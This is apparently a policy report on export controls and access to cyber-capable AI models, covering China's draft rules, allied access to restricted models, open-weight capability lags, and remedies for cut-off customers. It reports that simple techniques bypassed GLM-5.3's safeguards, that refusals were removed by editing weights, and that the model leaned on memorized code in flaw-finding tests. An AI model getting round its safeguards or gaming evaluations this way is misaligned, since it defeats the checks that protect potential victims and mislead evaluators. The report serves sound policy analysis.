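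ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that no released Chinese model has passed the first threshold, and that the largest training runs reached about a fifth of it. Only four models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold by 20 October. The ranking test could therefore matter most. It is also the vaguest test, because the draft names no ranking body and a high place in one narrow category might be enough to meet it.

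Training data is a separate ground for control. A model trained on what China classes as "core data" could not be exported, and one trained on "important data" would need a licence unless such data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer met other conditions. The Straits Times implies that a model would be controlled only if it met both the data and size tests, but the law firm treats them as alternatives, which seems the better reading.

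A developer's obligations also depend on how the model reaches the customer. The table covers models that meet one of the three tests and are not on the list of banned technologies.

| Route to a foreign customer | Since 16 October | Under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries through an API, app or website | Probably no registration | Outside the control on models |
| Weights licensed to the customer | Registration before export | Licence |
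| Model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Depends on how the developer arranges the transfer | Automatic licence may be available |
| Open-weight release | Registration, judging by recent practice | Automatic licence; weights already public are exempt |

The registration duty is the main 2026 restriction already in force. It took effect with the draft and covers transfers that companies had begun but not finished. A ministry spokesperson told reporters, in answers reprinted by IT Home (2026), that the aim was to learn what companies export and to prevent risks. Registration is not a licence, and it has not stopped releases so far. A commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing deals abroad. Its author is an account linked to Chinese state television and so has an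 interest in making the process look easy.

The draft is milder than companies had reason to expect. In July, Reuters reported talks between the ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on limiting foreign access to both closed and open-weight models (Outlook India, *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*). Two sources also told Reuters that Chinese officials feared the United States would use Mythos to find flaws and attack Chinese interests. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the government may approve the changes before the end of the year, according to CNews (2026).

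The ministry justifies the cyber entries by the danger that non-state groups could attack critical systems. But a criminal group rarely needs a model's weights if it can get working exploits by querying a Chinese server. The exemption for API access would leave that route open unless officials decided that particular answers were themselves controlled technology. They might, since the law firm warns that the exemption does not cover everything a company sends through an API. The draft makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in China while selling its use abroad.

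China proposes to require licences for model weights but not to restrict remote access. This is almost the reverse of American practice in 2026. The US government cut off foreign users' remote access in June and has since deleted its only control on weights.

Chinese organisations cannot legitimately buy Anthropic's models, even through foreign subsidiaries. CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* reported that an Anthropic executive put the cost of the company's ownership rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, wants China to build its own equivalent of Mythos.

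### South Korea, India and Singapore

South Korea has the best-documented access of the three. The Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body that handles cyber incidents, was to join Project Glasswing in June along with Samsung and the phone company SK Telecom, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*. The agency still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the American order came ten days later. In July, The National Law Review still described Mythos as limited to approved US institutions, so the Korean agency may have waited much as ENISA did.

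South Korea is also trying to build its own models. Its government reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from the national programme for relying on components that others had trained. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets officials inspect AI companies, including some foreign ones, and demand documents from them, but it does not entitle a Korean agency to use a restricted-access model.

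The Financial Times listed India among the countries in Glasswing's June expansion, so at least one organisation there was due to receive Mythos from Anthropic under the same security conditions. The list does not show that the Indian government or any particular bank had the model. The Chinese draft could also affect Indian businesses, which use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that these businesses face uncertainty about future releases and commercial use. They can keep running copies they already have.

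Singapore was not on that list. Its banks can apply to the companies' programmes like anyone else, but no government arrangement for Mythos is publicly known. Singapore's main national language model, SEA-LION, switched to a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. China's draft would not affect the base model already published, but a later one above the thresholds would need at least an automatic licence. Beijing promises easier treatment for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. This could give smaller countries a reason to join.

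All three countries require a licence to export listed software and technology, including by electronic transfer. Their lists largely follow the international ones, so an ordinary general-purpose model probably needs no licence there either.

| Country | Control over outgoing models | Power to test incoming models | Dependence on foreign approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Licences for listed tools; wide rule on military and security users in embargoed countries and China | By agreement with developers | High for Mythos and Astra: the developers and the US government |
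| China | Registration now; licences and bans proposed; API access mostly exempt | Security assessments for some public services in China | Low for its own models; Anthropic and OpenAI do not serve it |
| South Korea | Licences for listed tools | Documents and inspections under the AI Basic Act; model tests mostly by agreement | High for Mythos; national models in development |
| India | Licences for listed tools | Mainly voluntary | High for Mythos; some exposure to Chinese licensing |
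| Singapore | Licences for listed tools | Mainly voluntary | High for American models; its national model uses a Chinese base |

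## Downloadable weights, resale and theft

Anthropic and OpenAI can limit a hacking capability to approved users, but only until another developer publishes the weights of a model that is about as good. Recent estimates put this lag between closed and downloadable models at four to eight months. Even before then, a customer may share its access, a competitor may train a model on the closed model's answers, or a thief may copy the weights.

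### How far open-weight models trail

Evaluators estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by testing it, finding the closed model with the most similar score, and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing office, assessed the same two. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI, rates the newer GLM-5.3.

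| Open-weight model | Evaluator | What the evaluator tested | Closest closed model | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
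| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch's index of cyber ability | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

The eight-month figure measures general ability, with cyber as only a fifth of the total. To combine the fields, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

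p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high.

AISI considers its result on simulated networks weaker evidence than its result on short tasks, because it used fewer networks than short tasks. AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to be catching up. However, Barry's newer estimate is near the top of AISI's current range.

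A short delay can still mean a large difference in ability. Anthropic released Mythos Preview during those few months, and it scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits.

### The newer open-weight models

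Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and later published its weights, according to TechInformed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model took over AISI's 32-step corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the best closed models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

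GLM-5.3 followed in August and came much closer to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Z.ai published the weights around the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

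Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

GLM-5.3 is further behind on long attacks. It completed 3 of 13 multistage scenarios at least once in tests by the security-testing company Irregular, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

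Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had added to open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the answer relied partly on code the model had memorized in training. Tests on such code may therefore overstate how well the model finds flaws in software that wasn't in its training data. However, Anthropic's researchers used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser engine and in wireless and graphics drivers.

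Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one full-length attempt at its 32-step network costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer close a user's account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems operate only where someone chooses to run them. The training comes with the weights, but users can undo it. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering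 the weights, and the model could still do most of its normal work.

Many attackers could misuse a downloadable model without altering it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. In CAISI's tests, the older GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused exploit-writing tasks that stated no criminal purpose.

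US and EU export rules mostly exclude published weights, while Chinese developers have had to register with their government but have still been able to publish. The remaining restriction is the developer's licence, which may influence a bank but which criminals will ignore. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the GLM-5.3 licence requires some very large companies to undergo a review by Z.ai, while the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash comes under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

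Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to customers of a few closed-model companies. The argument is strong in the case of a hospital that Anthropic would never have approved for access, because the hospital could run a downloaded model without sending its data to an American company, and nobody could cut off its access. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks the same privacy could transform cybercrime, because attackers could use such models at many stages of their work without a provider watching them.

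### Ways around an approved-user list

Closed models can also reach people the developer has not approved. Which rules apply and who could notice depend on how those people get access.

| Route | Main rules | Who could detect a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud reseller | The developer's and the reseller's contracts | The reseller; the developer, if it sees the usage records |
| Foreign subsidiary of an approved customer | The customer's access agreement; the developer's country and ownership rules | The parent company; the developer, if it can see where users log in |
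| Contractor with a customer's login | The access agreement; computer-crime law if the contractor had no permission | The customer, from its login records |
| Imitation from answers | Terms that forbid using answers to train a competing model | The developer, from unusual patterns of use |
| Stolen weights | Computer-crime and trade-secret law | The developer or the company that hosts its servers |

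Contracts are the main control on the first three routes, because US export rules do not generally treat remote use as an export. The June order against Anthropic was an exception. The November chip rule can apply to a reseller, but only if the reseller supplies a very large amount of computing power to companies the rule covers.

Resellers make breaches harder for a developer to notice. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, Anthropic would depend largely on Amazon to spot a customer that was sharing its access.

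The ownership rule only partly addresses subsidiaries, because it would not stop an approved American bank from letting its Shanghai office log in. Anthropic forbids this because China is not on its list of supported countries, but if the office connects through the bank's own network, Anthropic may see only an American IP address.

Anthropic may have directly supplied the telecom company that worried the White House, as a source close to the company indicated. If so, there may have been no breach of contract to detect, and the mistake was in the vetting.

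Closing the account stops a contractor who misuses a model through a borrowed login, but a contractor who obtains the weights can share them with anyone. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model.

### Imitation and theft

A developer can train a model to imitate another by using the other model's answers as training examples, a process called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to build competing models this way, but a company in another country may be hard to sue. A trade-secret claim is also uncertain, because the law often allows people to study a product they obtained lawfully. The original developer's case may therefore depend on whether the imitator broke a valid contract or used false accounts.

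Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The claim is unproven, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Two models can give similar answers without distillation if they learned from the same public text.

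Restricting access to the best cyber models makes them harder to imitate through distillation, since fewer people can collect their answers to train on. However, Anthropic sells a public version of Mythos 5 that answers ordinary programming questions, and much of a model's hacking skill comes from its programming skill. An imitator could learn something useful from those answers without seeing an exploit. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind US models on exploits. That would make sense if Kimi K3 had learned from public models that refuse to write exploits.

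Stealing model weights is a crime in the United States and the EU. The AI Act separately requires developers to protect models with systemic risk. Export law adds little, because a thief would not apply for a licence.

An approved list can fail to protect a model's weights once recipients hold copies, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta announced that it would give the weights to researchers it approved individually. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, mostly keep their weights on servers that they or their cloud partners control.

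No theft of Mythos or Astra weights is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because an intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to hide the theft, and the developer might never notice it.

### Whether a few months are worth having

The argument that restriction is pointless is based on GLM-5.3. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, and by September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was about as good on one important test. Foreign defenders gained even less time than American ones. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 about two weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, although Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview.

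Anthropic replies that the delay gave its partners a head start, during which, by an early count, they found more than 10,000 flaws. The value of that head start depends on how long it takes to fix the flaws and install the fixes.

Suppose an approved company finds a serious flaw in a product on the day it gets a new model. The product's manufacturer takes 90 days to publish a fix, and a hospital takes another 90 to install it. If attackers had the same model from the first day, they could exploit the flaw at the hospital for up to 180 days. If they got an equivalent model 140 days later, roughly the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, they could exploit it for only up to 40 days.

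That calculation assumes that attackers learn nothing from the fix, but they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. If they could write an exploit as soon as the fix came out, the hospital would be exposed for 90 days, still half as long as without the head start. Anthropic used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to build an exploit from two publicly known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome. It took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40. At that price, installing a fix slowly could cancel much of the benefit of finding the flaw early.

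Data on patching gives limited support to each side. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November still had no known fix, so attackers with GLM-5.3 may be able to find many of them. ENISA's survey of IT service providers also showed that critical patches often take months to install. But a browser that updates itself can protect most of its users within days of a fix, so the head start helps them far more than it helps a hospital that installs updates by hand.

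Researchers could get better evidence by tracking the flaws that Glasswing partners found before the end of August. They could measure how many affected machines had the fix by the day Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and test how many of the flaws GLM-5.3 can find without help. Restriction would look worthwhile if most of the machines had the fix and GLM-5.3 could find most of the flaws. If few machines had the fix, the head start probably helped few people beyond Anthropic's partners. If GLM-5.3 could find hardly any of the flaws, restriction would have given defenders more time than the published estimates suggest.

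In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that organisations had not patched. Records of real attacks since then would also help show whether this has happened. If most of those attacks used flaws with fixes already available, faster patching would prevent more of them than a longer head start.

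## Gaps for six kinds of recipient, and proposals to close them

A German power company and an Indian bank that want the same American model both have to ask its developer, and the Commerce Department could cut them both off with one letter. Neither has a legal right to the model, to a warning before losing access, or to an appeal afterwards.

### Six applicants for one American model

Suppose an American developer runs a restricted-access model in Virginia and lets approved customers query it. It vets applicants much as Anthropic does. It also sells the EU a version with stronger safeguards, so the AI Act applies to the model, though nearly all the duties fall on the developer rather than its customers.

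The table describes the position in early December 2026. The first row applies to every applicant, and the other rows add what is specific to each kind. "Unsettled" marks a point that no court or published rule has decided.

| Applicant | Who can refuse, and on what basis | Notice and appeal | Duties that come with access | If access stops overnight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six | The developer, at its discretion; Commerce, by letter to the developer (unsettled for remote use) | Only what the contract gives | Permission from a system's owner before testing it; no sharing of logins | They keep what they have found; nobody has to supply a replacement |
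| Member state's cyber agency | The developer, under its terms for governments | Its government can lobby Washington | Defensive use only; helping with flaw reports under NIS2 | ENISA and other agencies would probably lose access on the same day |
| German power company | The developer, if others seem more important or less risky | It can apply again | Supplier checks and incident reports under NIS2 | Its searches stop, but its security duties continue |
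| French intelligence service | The developer, if the work is offensive | Talks between governments | Limits in the contract; the AI Act excludes systems used only for national security | Work stops, and the developer may still hold its recent prompts |
| Dutch security firm with non-EU staff | The developer, if the firm lacks a testing record or staff checks | It can apply again | Background checks; an EU licence for some exploits sent outside the EU (unsettled) | Tests for clients stop, and the firm may owe them compensation |
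| Indian bank | The developer, if it does not yet serve such customers | It can apply again | Indian law and the contract | Its searches stop, and no EU response team has to warn India about new flaws |
| Spanish subsidiary of a Chinese group | The developer, under its ownership rule | No remedy without a new owner | None, if refused | Nothing to lose, unless it got in through a reseller |

The Dutch firm's non-EU staff make little difference to its access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the June order used a definition of "foreign" that covers any organisation not incorporated in the United States, so the firm's Dutch director and its Indian tester were equally foreign. The exemption of 26 June also covered the foreign employees of listed organisations, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports,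 so the Indian tester could have used the model if the firm had been listed.

The tester's nationality could matter if the model's answers contained controlled technology. US law has a version of the deemed-export rule for releases abroad, so showing such an answer to an Indian citizen in Amsterdam can count as a re-export to India.

The Spanish subsidiary's main obstacle is the developer's own policy. No published US or EU rule generally forbids it to query a model in Virginia. Anthropic would refuse it if the Chinese group owned more than half of it. OpenAI publishes no ownership test for its cyber programme, so the subsidiary might pass OpenAI's check even if it failed Anthropic's.

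For the French service, Commerce would again have to argue that somebody might divert the model, because France is not among the ten countries in the military-intelligence rule that Commerce cited in June. Even if the service had secure access, an American company could see which systems it was studying, so some intelligence services would rather go without the model.

The European Commission could also restrict the model in the EU if it found a serious risk. In that case, the AI Act gives procedural rights to the developer but not to its customers.

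### Whether a query is an export

Commerce's power over all six applicants depends on whether answering a query from abroad counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that treating it as one is a stretch, because a user never sees the weights or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. The essay offers a good counterexample in compiled programs, which the deemed-export rule does not cover even though a skilled programmer can often reconstruct source code from them. It is hard to see why the possibility of reconstruction should make access to a chatbot a release if it doesn't make access to a compiled program one.

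In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was less critical of the government and called its legal authority "plausible". He has also raised the theory that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology. Just Security makes a related argument, that a foreign user could get controlled information, such as code for a missile guidance system, without obtaining the model's weights.

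That theory fits the law better, but it would require the developer to sort answers instead of customers. The German power company could receive most answers without a licence, but a few would need one. Lutnick's June letter instead restricted two whole models.

### The same applicants with a French developer or public weights

Now suppose that the developer is French and hosts a comparable general-purpose model in Paris. Alternatively, suppose that the American developer publishes its weights.

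| Applicant | French developer | Public weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member state's cyber agency | No export licence; the developer can still refuse | Runs its own copy without anyone's approval |
| German power company | No export licence; the developer can still refuse | Runs its own copy, if it has the chips and staff |
| French intelligence service | A supplier under French law | Keeps its prompts to itself |
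| Dutch security firm with non-EU staff | No licence for staff in the Netherlands, whatever their nationality; unsettled for staff who log in from outside the EU | All its staff can use the model |
| Indian bank | No licence for ordinary queries, unless a catch-all applies; probably one for a copy of a specialised attack package | Runs its own copy |
| Spanish subsidiary of a Chinese group | No licence for use in Spain | Can download the model, but US rules restrict its purchase of advanced chips |

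Using a French developer would protect the European applicants from most American orders, because a model trained in Paris is usually not subject to US export law, but it would not give them a right to the model. France could also restrict exports to customers outside the EU by adding an entry to its national control list, so the Indian bank would depend on the French government's discretion instead of the American government's. India belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, as Bromley and Brockmann note, but the EU's widest general export authorisation does not cover exports to India.

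The Spanish subsidiary gains most from the change, because an item used in Spain has not left the EU. The French authority could step in if it knew that a controlled tool was going on to China. The US would also keep some influence. If the French developer served many Chinese-owned companies from a large data centre with American chips, the November chip rule might require a US licence for the data centre.

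Anyone with suitable hardware, including criminals, can run a model whose weights are public. The subsidiary could probably run a copy on rented chips, since the November rule applies only to more than several hundred advanced chips.

### Four gaps

The law on remote use is unsettled in both the United States and Europe. This is the most important uncertainty in the tables because approved customers normally use these models remotely.

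Allied governments have no right to notice or an explanation before the United States cuts off their organisations. This problem predates the Anthropic order. The National Law Review reports that in April 2025 BIS used a private letter to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and that the only public record was Nvidia's filing. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and the US government reversed its position that July without publishing anything.

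Even Britain's access depends on informal requests. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, reports that the White House asked Anthropic, OpenAI and others to withhold models from the UK's AI Security Institute, then reversed its decision after lobbying by a British minister. This would explain why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1. But the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same weeks, so the companies may not all have followed the request.

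The EU has no power to make a developer supply anyone. On 1 December, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted US public-sector teams on an Amazon cloud built for government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Approved customers there can also use it for work covered by US arms-export rules. No comparable service for European agencies is publicly known.

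There is also no common vetting standard, so the Dutch firm has to prove its identity and testing record separately to each developer. If Commerce imposed a licence requirement, the firm might have to satisfy officials who had not seen the evidence it gave the developers.

### How allies reacted to the June cut-off

President Emmanuel Macron raised the problem with President Trump over lunch at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, five days after the order. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also there. Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", as quoted by The National Law Review. He argued this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products.

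Macron did not object to controlling dangerous models. In an AP report carried by Newsday (2026), he called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger but described their response as "strictly nationalist". He wanted the countries' security agencies to cooperate directly and promised more money for French AI in case they did not.

His commercial warning is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many models. That shows customers have alternatives. But OpenRouter's users can switch models unusually easily, and Chinese models are cheap, so the figure is weak evidence about the order's effect.

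Other Europeans stressed that they were allies. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said sharing the best models was in everyone's "mutual interest" because American and European financial systems are connected (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". The order came just as Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supplies (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026).

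Diplomats immediately looked for a way round the ban. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report, describes talks with Lutnick about giving access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Nine days later, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as US organisations.

The later talks have produced little. According to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays Politico Europe, France wanted a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents, but the United States would not join a statement with the other six members. A White House official called the plan vague and feared needless bureaucracy. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* gives a more positive account of the ministers' October meeting, but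 the resulting document was France's own summary, which not every participant had approved. France planned to try again in December.

### Who each proposal would help

Politicians, lawyers and researchers have proposed or discussed at least seven remedies. Some are only sketches, and none would help all six applicants get access.

| Proposal | Gap it could narrow | Applicants it would help | Applicants it would leave out |
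| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published US control | Remote use, if the text covers it | All could learn the rule; none would gain a right to the model | Probably the Spanish subsidiary |
| Licence exceptions for allies | Allied supply | The agency, power company, French service and Dutch firm, if their countries qualify | The Indian bank, unless India qualifies; probably the Spanish subsidiary |
| Statutory process with review | Notice and appeal | The developer directly; its approved customers indirectly | The Spanish subsidiary, which the developer's own rule excludes |
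| Mutual recognition of vetted users | Vetting | The power company and Dutch firm most | The Indian bank and probably the Spanish subsidiary; the French service would need its own arrangement |
| New Wassenaar entry | Remote use and common definitions | None directly | All six, as far as access is concerned |
| Continuity clauses | The cost of losing access without notice | The power company and Indian bank, if they can negotiate | The Spanish subsidiary; small firms with little bargaining power |
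| European capacity | Supply | The five applicants in the EU, perhaps including the Spanish subsidiary | The Indian bank, unless Europe exports the model |

### A published control, with exceptions for allies

The temporary control category that Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest in Mondaq would give every developer a published threshold. BIS used the category for AI in January 2020, when it added software that automates the analysis of satellite images and required a licence to export it to every country except Canada.

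That precedent also shows the danger for foreign customers. A similar control on cyber-capable models would put the German power company and the Indian bank in a licensing queue that does not exist today. The threshold would also be hard to define. Training compute is a poor measure of hacking ability, and if BIS published its hacking tests, developers could train models to score just below the limit. The existing US benchmarks are presumably classified partly for a similar reason. BIS would also have to state whether the control covers remote use, since adding an item to a control list would not settle that.

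Exceptions for allies could shorten the queue. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants priority access for the Five Eyes intelligence partners, especially Australia and the UK, because the United States relies on those relationships. The other two partners are Canada and New Zealand. None of the six applicants is from a Five Eyes country, so the proposal as reported would not help any of them.

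Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a wider group at the G7. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that he wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to advanced models and on a chip trade that excludes China. He has a commercial interest in keeping foreign customers. India attended the summit as a guest, but it is unclear whether such a coalition would include Indian banks.

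American policy has been moving the other way. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule removed the exception for allies in the old AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Brazil and three other countries, but exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent if they meet reporting requirements.

The best argument against country exceptions is that a spy can use an account in an allied country. Combining such an exception with checks on each customer would reduce that risk. Recipients could still lose access, because BIS can suspend any licence exception without notice.

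### A statutory process with review

The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes clear protocols for shutting down and restoring a model. The June dispute ended in private letters, so outsiders don't know what would satisfy the government next time. The center calls this a "standing risk premium" on advanced AI. It also worries that developers will disclose fewer flaws if disclosure leads to a recall.

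An article in War on the Rocks goes further and proposes creating an AI security review agency by statute. It argues that the current tools are opaque, unpredictable and open to political influence, and that officials need remedies proportionate to the problem. In a statement quoted by MEXC, Anthropic similarly asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

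Officials will object that a review takes too long in an emergency, so a law could allow an immediate order that expires after, say, ten days unless officials publish a reason and an independent reviewer agrees. Under a ten-day limit, officials would have had to publish their reason for the June restrictions by 22 June to keep them in force.

Critics of government control have the opposite worry, that a statute could make permanent a voluntary framework that the Center for American Progress already describes as "de facto licensing". Commerce's legal claim to control remote access is currently weak, so a law that clearly gave it that power might leave foreign customers worse off, unless the law also limited how officials could use it.

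A process that is fair to developers might still be unfair to foreigners. Anthropic could appeal under such a law, but the German power company would depend on Anthropic to appeal. The proposals would help the six applicants more if Congress also required notice to allied governments and let affected customers submit evidence. Trahan thinks the administration's position may shift now that Democrats have won a majority in Congress.

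### Recognising each other's checks

The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group, which would build on a US–EU commitment to pursue mutual recognition in cybersecurity. Britain and Canada agreed in October to work on compatible AI security standards "to enable recognition", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

Neither text provides for recognising vetted users, so recognition would be a further step. A German authority might check the power company's identity, owners and security staff once, and American developers would accept the result. The Commission's planned guidance on which European organisations should get access could supply the criteria for the check.

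But everyone would depend on the least careful authority in the system. A Spanish office might approve the Chinese-owned subsidiary because EU law generally treats it like other local companies. An American developer would then have to break its own ownership rule or reject a certificate it had promised to accept. Governments also rarely share the intelligence that leads them to distrust a company.

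A modest version seems more achievable. Authorities could certify facts, such as who owns a firm and whether it has tested systems professionally, while the developer still decided whom to supply. This would save the Dutch firm a good deal of paperwork and give it certified evidence to cite if a developer refused it.

### A new Wassenaar entry

Nobody has publicly proposed a Wassenaar entry for cyber-capable models themselves. The nearest thing is a 2025 code of practice on commercial hacking tools, in which 27 states, including the United States, France and Germany, committed to explore updates to export-control regimes. Bromley and Brockmann's list of the 27 does not include India or Spain.

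A Wassenaar entry is attractive because it would reach many countries. EU members would apply it through the common EU list, and at least 22 countries outside Wassenaar and the EU follow the Wassenaar or EU lists. One definition of a controlled model, with a note on remote use, could replace several conflicting national ones.

But Russia could block it, and the German Marshall Fund considers such consensus-based groups structurally unable to keep up with AI. China is not a member. The Trump administration is also hostile to slow international bodies. According to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*, national cyber director Sean Cairncross told a Singapore conference in October that the new cybersecurity problems cannot be handed over to such bodies.

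Even if every member agreed, a control list only determines which exports need permission. It cannot require a developer to supply a bank, or require a government to warn its allies.

### Continuity clauses in contracts

Customers can act on their own by writing continuity clauses into their contracts. The National Law Review advises companies to treat the legal restrictions on a model as seriously as its abilities, because American restrictions arrive quickly and often without a published document. It also warns that switching to a Chinese model carries its own legal risks.

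A useful clause would require the developer to pass on any government order as soon as the law allows, hand over unfinished findings and refund unused fees. The power company could also insist on a replacement model that its staff had already tested. Some of this is compulsory for a bank in the EU when the service supports a critical function.

No contract can oblige an American company to disobey its government. Some customers might ask for a third party in Frankfurt to hold a copy of the weights in escrow and release it if the service stops, but the copy would still be subject to US export law. If Commerce had already required a licence for transfers of the model, the escrow agent would need one before giving the weights to the power company, at the time when a licence was hardest to get. Keeping another copy would also increase the risk of theft.

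### European capacity

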